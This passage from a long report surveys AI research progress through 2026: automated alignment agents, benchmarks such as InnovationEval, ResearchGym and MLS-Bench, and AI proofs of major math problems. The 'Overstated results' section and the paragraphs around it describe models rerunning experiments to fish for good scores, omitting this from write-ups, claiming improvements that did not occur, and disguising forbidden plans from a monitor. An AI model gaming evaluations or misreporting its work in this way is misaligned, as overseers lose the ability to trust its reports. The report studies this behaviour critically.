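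The improvements were real but partial. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a web version of the study, that the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparisons on sycophancy. The best methods may also have damaged other abilities. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the check for lost abilities because it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

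### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had published on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to exceed the best human score.

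The comparison favours the agents in two ways, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test a method, see the score and try again, but the human researchers could not. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities. This suggests that training methods are hard to get right at the first attempt, whoever proposes them.

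The human researchers were paid $150 an hour, so eight hours of work cost up to $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents running for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the GPUs. Because a program did the scoring, nobody had to read 150 proposals to find the good ones. For small, measurable repairs like these, AI is probably already cheaper than paying people to propose methods they cannot test.

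It is less clear that the agents invented much. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods followed one approach from a 2023 paper, and for power seeking, 95% used a well-known family of training methods. Much of the work adapted and combined known techniques, which puts it on the border between the first and second tiers.

Chen and colleagues then ran extra agents that could test a method only if another model judged it sufficiently novel. The best sycophancy method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, while the human ideas scored 36. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Agents can evidently produce less familiar ideas when rewarded for it, but those ideas are not always better.

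The study's success may also be hard to repeat on other alignment problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge. On those tasks, automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The study avoided this problem because benchmarks already existed for the ten failures.

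### InnovationEval

InnovationEval, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, tests the second route more directly. As *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) explains, Epoch AI picked a training method that human researchers had recently invented and gave the problem it solved to AI models that had never seen the paper describing it. Epoch AI wanted to see whether the models could find a method that worked as well, even if it was different.

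The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training, meaning further training after a model has learned from a large body of text. GRPO, a common alternative, has a model try each problem several times and then makes the more successful attempts more likely. GRPO gives each attempt one overall score, which shows little about which part of a failed answer was wrong.

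SDPO uses more of the available information, such as the error message or failed-test details returned when a model's code fails. A second copy of the model receives this feedback and reassesses the original answer piece by piece, and training moves the first copy towards the second copy's assessments. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, tested it on 131 contest-style programming problems. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

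Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each. The models worked without internet access and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the training, analyse the results and decide what to try next. Their goal was to beat a strong existing method. A model's result is the share of SDPO's improvement that its own method achieved:

share of SDPO's gain = (new method − baseline) / (SDPO − baseline)

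A score of 0% means the new method is no better than the existing one, and 100% means it is as good as SDPO. In the original paper, GRPO scored 41.2% and SDPO scored 48.8%, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. If the gap between the baseline and SDPO were the same here, a score of 15% would be an improvement of about 1.1 points.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. The baseline could have improved further in the extra time, so Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of real time. They also counted only improvement within the scope of the task. On that basis, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and even this small gain appears to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

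Claude Fable 5 did worse. Its method failed to improve performance, although its write-up claimed that it had.

The contrast with Anthropic's study is probably due to a difference in how hard the targets were. The alignment agents in that study started with small models chosen because they had plenty of room to improve, and competed with untested human ideas. Sol and Fable 5 had to improve on a strong baseline, and competed with a finished method that was good enough to publish. Computing power does not explain the contrast, because the alignment agents used about 75 GPU-hours on training for each failure (150 methods at half an hour each), one-fortieth of what each model in InnovationEval received.

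### Overstated results

Both models in InnovationEval exaggerated their achievements. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better scores. Their reasoning records show that both recognised this would falsely inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training).

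Suppose a method has no effect, but its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above its true score. If the true human improvement is 7.6 points, this useless method would appear to achieve 20% of it, which is more than Sol's adjusted result.

The write-ups made the problem harder to spot. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, while Sol left them out. Both described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion, but conclude that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully.

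Agents also cheated in Anthropic's study, where a monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. In others, it had disguised a forbidden plan or built training data that imitated a benchmark. None of the flagged methods was among the study's reported results, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard.

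Anthropic's safeguards probably helped. The agents had to describe each method before they knew its score, and a monitor compared the description with the code. A separate program did the scoring, so the agents could not choose which measurements to report. But Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

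GPT-5.6 Sol has shown similar problems outside InnovationEval. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation cases in which the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR (2026) began measuring Sol's time horizon before the model's release, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. When METR counted every cheating attempt as a failure, the horizon was about 11.3 hours.

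Overstatement makes AI research harder to check even when the work is good, because a reader who can't trust the write-up has to examine the code and, for a method like SDPO, train the model again.

### Other tests of method invention

Several other benchmarks test whether agents can invent methods in machine learning. They differ mainly in what they withhold.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They gave agents each paper's data, scoring code and comparison methods, but withheld its new method. An agent running on GPT-5 tried each of the five tasks three times and beat the comparison methods in only one of the 15 runs. Each task was divided into smaller ones, and the agent completed about a quarter of these on average.

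In its one success, the agent did better than the original researchers. ResearchGym therefore shows that an agent can do this, and also how often it fails. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between their best and typical results. All of these models are several generations old, so the failure rate is a poor guide to what current models can do.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and shows agents the best human methods. It sets 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent receives the code for at least three strong human methods and has to improve on them by changing a single component, such as the objective that training optimises. It cannot search the web, make the model much larger or alter the scoring. Because the agent is given the best method the researchers could reproduce, it can't succeed just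 by remembering that method.

The scoring also tests whether a method works across different settings. MLS-Bench gives 0 to the worst human method and 0.5 to the best, so a score above 0.5 beats the best human method. It then takes the geometric mean of the scores from at least three settings, which may use different data or larger models. Lyu and colleagues found that leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were far from reliably beating the human methods.

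| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it does not receive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval | A strong existing method and 3,000 GPU-hours | The SDPO paper and internet access | Best model achieved 15% of SDPO's gain |
| ResearchGym | Data, scoring code and comparison methods from five papers | The new method in each paper | GPT-5 beat the comparison methods in 1 of 15 runs |
| MLS-Bench | Code for the strongest human methods | Web access and control of the scoring | Models are far from reliably beating the human methods |

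Two older benchmarks have related designs. InnovatorBench has 20 tasks from research on language models, such as filtering training data or designing a reward, and its reference solutions are hidden. MLRC-Bench uses problems from machine learning competitions and gives agents five hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues list MLRC-Bench as open to contamination, meaning a model may have seen solutions during training and could score well from memory.

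A different safeguard is to hide the final test. In AutoResearchExam, a set of 29 tasks from Bespoke Labs, agents spend 24 hours improving a score they can see, while a hidden test measures whether the improvement generalises. The models' ranking changes with the time allowed, so a benchmark that stops after a few hours may rank a different model first from one that runs for a day.

MLS-Bench provides some of the most useful evidence for comparing the two forecasts. Its agents were noticeably better at engineering-style tuning of existing methods than at inventing methods that survived testing. Both kinds of work can be scored automatically, so a difference in how hard they are to check does not obviously explain the gap. This supports the tier-by-tier forecast, but only to a limited extent, because a claim about a general method needs tests in several settings, while a tuned configuration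 only has to work once.

AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's agents fit the checkability forecast better. Both produced useful techniques in areas where a program could score each attempt, while agents still could not reliably reproduce published studies. AI had therefore reached the invention of techniques by May 2025, in the first sense of "reached". It has not reached, in the second sense, techniques that have to beat strong human methods in new settings.

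### What a test based on one paper can show

InnovationEval's result is based on one paper, SDPO's. A model that could match half of all similar papers would still fail on a randomly chosen one half the time. Testing two models does not remove this problem, because a paper that is unusually hard for one is probably hard for the other. Producing one method as good as SDPO would have been more informative than failing, because it would have shown that AI can do this kind of work at least once.

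The result also does not mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher, because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and people try many training methods that never become successful papers. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same starting code, the same 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO, and some of them would probably fail too.

SDPO does not work equally well on every task. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied it to writing fast GPU programs. The version that used feedback from running the code scored 26.3%, while the version without it scored 30.4%. Results varied widely between runs, but the feedback did not help in any of the three. This may be because the task already gave the model a detailed numerical score for each attempt, so the feedback added little.

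If Epoch AI had used a task like that one, a perfect copy of SDPO might have looked like a failure. A stronger test would compare the AI's method with several human methods in more than one setting. MLS-Bench does this, but each of its tasks covers only one component, so it provides weaker evidence about whether an agent can manage a whole project.

Tests built on a hidden paper also go out of date quickly. By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, there were new models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI plans to repeat the exercise, which will require new papers. Owen and Bye expect the results to change, because recent models already score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

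### Ideas or execution

A model can fail to invent a good technique because it doesn't come up with a good idea or because it can't make a good idea work. The newer models provide a partial test of which cause applies, since they no longer had to come up with SDPO.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in InnovationEval by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several disappointing experiments and promoted a different change that contributed little. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

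If ideas were the only obstacle, a model with the paper in front of it should have scored close to 100%. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas also remains a bottleneck. This fits the results of the replication benchmark RECLAIM, where the agent did worst when it had to write the code itself. But some failures may come from poor decisions. Fable 5.1 may have had a bug in its code or abandoned a sound approach too early, and the score is the same either way.

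Experts who examined the methods that agents proposed for MLS-Bench also found weaknesses in the ideas themselves. New mechanisms were rare and often poorly justified. Giving the agents more computing power, attempts or background information was not enough to solve this. Lyu and colleagues think much of the difficulty lies between having an idea and coding it, when agents must choose experiments and interpret the results.

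The agents in ResearchGym had similar weaknesses. They were impatient, managed their time badly and put too much confidence in weak hypotheses. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found that agents could do the engineering for two research projects but responded unimaginatively to design flaws and struggled to back out of dead ends.

Anthropic's study, by contrast, found that agents performed about equally well whether they started from an idea written by an experienced researcher or chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches of each kind. When suitable methods already exist in the literature and a test takes about half an hour, an agent can start with an ordinary idea and correct it many times, so the quality of the first idea matters less.

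That advantage shrinks as experiments get longer. Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. An agent with a fixed budget could test only a few methods instead of hundreds, so it would have to choose them much more carefully.

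## Solving long-open problems in mathematics

A correct proof settles its question for good, whereas researchers have to test a new training method on other models and data. Mathematicians can also write a proof in Lean and have a program check every step. During 2026, AI systems went from producing results that a journal might accept to proving some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

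### February to August 2026

In February, no result on Google DeepMind's grid ranked above Level 2, the level for publishable work. Its agent Aletheia had tried 700 Erdős problems, and the ones it solved on its own ranked at Level 0 or Level 1. Mathematicians were already working through the same list, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although some turned out to have older solutions. That is five or six a month, so Aletheia's two complete new solutions were a small addition.

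In May an AI system disproved a far better-known Erdős conjecture, which concerns the unit distance problem. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a carefully scaled grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum number grows only slightly faster than *n*, so that for any ε above zero it eventually stays below *n*^(1+ε). The AI system showed that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more than *n*^(1+ε) such pairs.

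Around the start of August, OpenAI published solutions by an early version of its Astra model to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It said that none had seen progress on its main question for at least a decade. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that the text the model generated to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) took this to be the cost of each problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not reported how many other problems it had paid for without finding a solution.

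### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite after a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that blow-up can happen, along with a version in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but controversial.

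The Clay Institute states the Navier-Stokes problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system proved the two that disprove smoothness. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest. A vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set its model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems on 1 September without expecting to solve any. The effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000, which worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts the cost at $10 million or more and adds that the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute expertise in the subject.

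That would probably put it in the cell of DeepMind's grid for landmark breakthroughs with essentially autonomous AI, which was empty in February. However, the autonomy grade is open to dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's coding tool. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its public release. But OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If the data did, some of the pair's ideas may have reached the agents through training.

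### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, analysed the collection four days later:

- OpenAI describes 63% of the problems as fully solved, and another 27% as solved in special cases.
- 42% came with a complete Lean proof, though nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems.
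- 21% of the results were counterexamples. Most of the others proved or disproved a general statement.
- OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

Leech and colleagues also count apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems. That ranking comes from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), for which AI models compared problems in pairs and judged which mattered more. It is a rough guide to importance and does not represent a consensus among mathematicians.

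The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge of the strip. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none in the strip has a real part below 1/8.

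This "quasi-Riemann" theorem limits how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from its predicted value. Ignoring smaller factors, the error is at most about *x*^(7/8), whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would give about *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10^16, those limits are 10^14 and 10^8. The mathematician Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a theorem was "complete science fiction".

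Some fields lost most of their best-known open problems overnight. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, wrote that the release claimed to solve every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public, including those in his grant proposals.

### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on the proof and announced the next day that every step was valid.

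A Lean check shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. For the Riemann hypothesis, this is much less work than reading the proof, because the statement is short. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main library of mathematics, endorsed the proof on 21 November.

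The proof was a collaboration. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge began in an easier area of mathematics, then guided Claude towards one where two ideas might combine. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On DeepMind's scale, the proof would therefore get a C for autonomy, lower than the Navier–Stokes result, even though the Riemann hypothesis is the more famous problem.

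On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, with versions in Lean, of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of computation. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The determinant adds some products of the entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. There are fast ways to compute the determinant, but the new proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the table's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the most important in computational complexity so far that year.

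### The Millennium Prize Problems in December 2026

VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which is still open. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Three other Millennium problems also remain open.

| Problem | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Shapes | Grigori Perelman proved it, and declined the prize in 2010 |
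| Navier–Stokes | Fluid flow | OpenAI's agents solved it in September; Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November |
| Riemann hypothesis | Prime numbers | Alpöge and Claude proved it in November |
| P versus NP | Computing | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | Shapes | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Solutions of equations | Open |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Elementary particles | Open |

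The Clay Institute has not awarded a prize for either of the 2026 solutions, and its rules prevent it from doing so soon. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* explains that a solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar publication, then undergo at least two years of scrutiny and gain broad acceptance. A solution published this month could not win the prize before December 2028. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

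Acceptance may take longer for the Riemann hypothesis, because the prize rules concern understanding as well as correctness. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said it expected the path from there to rigorous human understanding to be arduous.

### How often AI succeeds

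Famous proofs show only that AI has solved such problems at least once, so a measure of its reliability has to include the failures.

First Proof, a non-profit project that tests AI on research mathematics, fixes its problems in advance. For its third batch, in October 2026, it gave five systems ten problems that already had human solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty expert reviewers then graded the anonymised answers over two days, and a wrong answer cost points, so a system could do better by not answering. First Proof (2026) reports these results:

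| System | Correct in second batch | Cost | Correct in third batch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, software that calls OpenAI's model many times and checks its work | 7 | $3,200 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone (GPT-6 Astra in the third batch) | 5 | $117 | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| System built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model | Not tested | | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

GPT-6 Astra cost about $5 per correct answer and ProofCouncil about $210. The two extra answers that ProofCouncil got right cost more than $900 each. These figures exclude grading, which would have made up most of the total cost. Thirty reviewers worked for two days on at most 50 answers, which is more than one expert-day per answer.

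Success rates are much lower on problems that nobody has solved. OpenAI gave its October model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 9% of them, including full solutions to about 6%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues estimate that this would cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result would be about 11 times as high, or $1,100 to $11,000. That is still less than the pay of a mathematician who spends several months on a problem, but it leaves out the cost of checking the papers. The estimate also may not apply to the quasi-Riemann proof, which did not come from the standard procedure.

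The rate was similar in August on FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems. According to a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, AI had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. That is consistent with AI solving less significant problems first, but three solutions are too few to show how success varies between Epoch AI's four grades. The August figure also predates the model behind the October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

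First Proof's problems may be easier than open problems because each has a short solution that someone has already found. An open problem may need a proof of hundreds of pages, or may have no proof because the statement is false. A score of nine out of ten is therefore good evidence that AI can reliably produce routine research proofs of up to a dozen pages, but weak evidence that it can settle famous conjectures.

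The broadest count of resolved problems comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026. This is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

djbinder found no support for the idea that AI had mainly refuted false conjectures, which can take only a single counterexample. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. However, the ranking measures fame rather than difficulty, and it cannot show whether a solution needed a new method.

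### Grades that change afterwards

A benchmark with fixed problems can change once AI starts solving them. A smaller version of FrontierMath: Open Problems existed by February 2026, and Epoch AI has revised the benchmark several times since.

On 5 March Epoch AI removed a problem that AI had solved, because it decided that no solution would be publishable in its own right. On 31 July it removed a second problem, about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points), because in hindsight it also fell short of the minimum standard for notability. Both decisions may be right, but a problem can look less interesting once someone has solved it, and removing one that AI has solved lowers AI's score. If the March problem had stayed and counted, AI's record in August might have been four out of 51, or 8%, instead of 6%. Epoch AI has also removed problems for other reasons, such as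 verifiers that could miss a correct solution, so it does not only delete AI's successes.

Autonomy grades have moved in AI's favour. At first Epoch AI credited AI only with solutions it had found completely autonomously, and credited people with everything else. Two cases in August showed how hard that rule was to apply:

- The Hadamard matrix of order 668. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A researcher from Anthropic reported finding one with 668 rows, and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.
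- The inverse Galois problem for M23. This asks for an equation whose solutions have a particular pattern of symmetry, called M23. A team solved it with AI, but one of its members thought it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI marked it as solved by humans.

In both cases Epoch AI relied on the solvers' own account of who did what. Some solvers have a stake in who gets credit, including those who work for the company that makes the model. On 16 September Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and suggested counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. The same proof could count as human work in August and as AI work in September, so any graph of AI's progress on the benchmark should apply the same rule to every solution.

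### What was new in the proofs

In July, Epoch AI thought that AI's best mathematics had only applied known techniques, which would make it first-tier work. The October papers are a harder test of that view because they include much stronger results, and some experts have commented on how the proofs work.

Roman Sauer recognised one of the tools in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as problems can be. The tool is a trick from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. It replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat when seen close up, like the surface of the Earth) with a different kind of mathematical object. Sauer has used it successfully and repeatedly, including in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert later extended that work.

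In Proofs and Prompts, Sauer called these solutions "deeply creative" and said that mathematicians themselves tend to apply the same few tricks again and again. By the definitions used here, the solutions are first-tier work done extremely well. The model found two places where an existing tool would work but where the tool's inventor had apparently not tried it.

Experts are more divided about the quasi-Riemann theorem. Leech and colleagues list its originality as "nothing much", with a question mark. The paper on the theorem describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, which sounds like combining known tools. But it also proves a new sieve, a way of counting numbers by filtering out the unwanted ones, which other mathematicians can reuse.

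Frank Calegari, a number theorist, was more surprised by the result than by the method. Leech and colleagues quote his view that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Four other papers in the release cite the theorem, and at least one later paper builds on it. But those papers may use only its conclusion, since many results depend on where the zeros are. The sieve will count as an important technique if mathematicians use it to prove theorems about something else.

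The release also contains a clear example of a new technique, although it has no practical use. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its component frequencies, and the standard fast method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. The new algorithm replaces log *n* with log *n* to the power 0.9999999999999. For a trillion measurements, that would save less than one step in a trillion, ignoring constant factors. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) does not expect anyone to deploy the algorithm soon, but does expect that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 results could do all sorts of new things with them.

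Nobody can yet make a similar judgement about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof's 17 million lines may contain a new theory, several new techniques or a very long combination of old ones. Lean can confirm that the proof is correct, but it can't show which of these the proof contains.

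None of these experts identifies a new theory in the October papers. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, finds "tremendous ideas" in them but thinks they have made barely any progress on the central problems of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking number theory to the study of symmetry. Calegari also doubts that solving those problems would finish the subject, any more than the periodic table finished chemistry. Solving an open problem lets mathematicians ask further questions.

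### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. They object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because they consider solving a problem only a "tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

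The medallists argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights and methods. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify it, often for years, until a student could learn it from a textbook. If a company announces a solution in a rush, without isolating the new ideas or citing earlier work properly, it skips most of that process. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers faster and faster could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

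Other mathematicians have developed parts of this case. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that understanding can't be separated from usefulness, because people who lack understanding don't know which questions they need to ask. Tao (2026) worries about the supply of good problems. Anyone can invent endless open questions, such as the value of some remote digit of pi, but very few would teach mathematicians anything. Tao compares this to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean.

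More than 7,200 people had signed the Fields medallists’ letter by 16 September, but not every medallist had. Timothy Gowers, who won the medal in 1998, explained his decision in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). Two other critics replied in Proofs and Prompts’ *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Both agree that understanding matters but dispute what follows from that.

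Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand and on proofs too long for any one person to absorb. Using machine-made proofs that a program has verified would extend that practice. Nguyen would consider it a discovery in itself if celebrated problems turned out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power.

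M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, blames the profession's own incentives. For decades, universities and journals have rewarded mathematicians for the number of results they publish, so he thinks it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them. Doğan also thinks the medallists missed a chance to press for a different system of rewards, and he questions their assumption that AI's abilities will stay confined to proving theorems.

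The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, supports both sides. Nguyen cites it as a proof that people accept and use although no one person can fully absorb it. Calegari points out that interest in the field fell after mathematicians announced the classification in 1983, even though rich questions remained. People did that work without AI, so solving a central problem can reduce interest in a field whoever solves it, but AI may now have this effect on many fields at once.

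First Proof's results partly support the medallists' complaint about writing. Its reviewers found the exposition generally weak, and judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. But seven of the solutions from ProofCouncil, which uses the same model, did so, and First Proof reports that the leading models cite the literature much better than before. Poor citation looks like a fault that developers can fix. OpenAI has also promised better exposition in future releases and money for workshops on understanding AI's major results.

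The medallists' stronger point is that a solved problem no longer reliably indicates a new technique. When only people solved famous problems, a solution nearly always came with a method that others could learn. The Riemann proof has not yet given others such a method, so the 32 resolutions in six months cannot be counted as 32 new techniques.

*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as they have earned it for proofs. These explanations make a result's ideas seem natural, which is closer to the real goal. AI systems could also compete to write them, but Lean could not score them, so a person would have to read each one and decide whether it helped.

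## Creating new theoretical frameworks

The AI proofs of 2026 answered questions that people had already stated, starting from axioms that mathematicians accepted. Creating a paradigm-level theory requires finding the question and supplying new starting assumptions. By early December 2026, no AI system had produced one that scientists accepted. Most of the evidence on whether AI could do so comes from tests of whether a model can repeat an old discovery.

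### What general relativity required

General relativity is Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. It replaced Newton's force, which acts between masses across empty space, with a curvature of space and time in which a freely falling object follows the straightest available path. *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy's paper on large language models (LLMs), uses the theory's history as a case study.

Einstein had to decide that Newton's theory needed replacing when nearly every observation agreed with it. The one known anomaly was Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts each century by about 43 arcseconds (roughly an eightieth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers attributed the difference to an unseen planet, Vulcan, which was a sensible guess because irregularities in the orbit of Uranus had led them to Neptune in 1846. A conflict between theories troubled Einstein more.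 Newton's gravity acted at a distance, while electromagnetism worked through fields, and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 covered only observers moving at constant velocity.

Einstein also had to introduce a new concept. In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, he realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. This led to the equivalence principle: within a small region, nobody can distinguish gravity from acceleration. The principle explained a coincidence in Newton's physics. Suppose an object has inertial mass *m*ᵢ (its resistance to being pushed) and gravitational mass *m*g (how strongly gravity pulls on it). Its acceleration *a* in a gravitational field of strength *g* follows from

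*m*ᵢ *a* = *m*g *g*.

All objects fall at the same rate only if each object's gravitational mass equals its inertial mass. Experiments had confirmed that the two are equal to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory did not explain why. If gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, the two masses must be equal.

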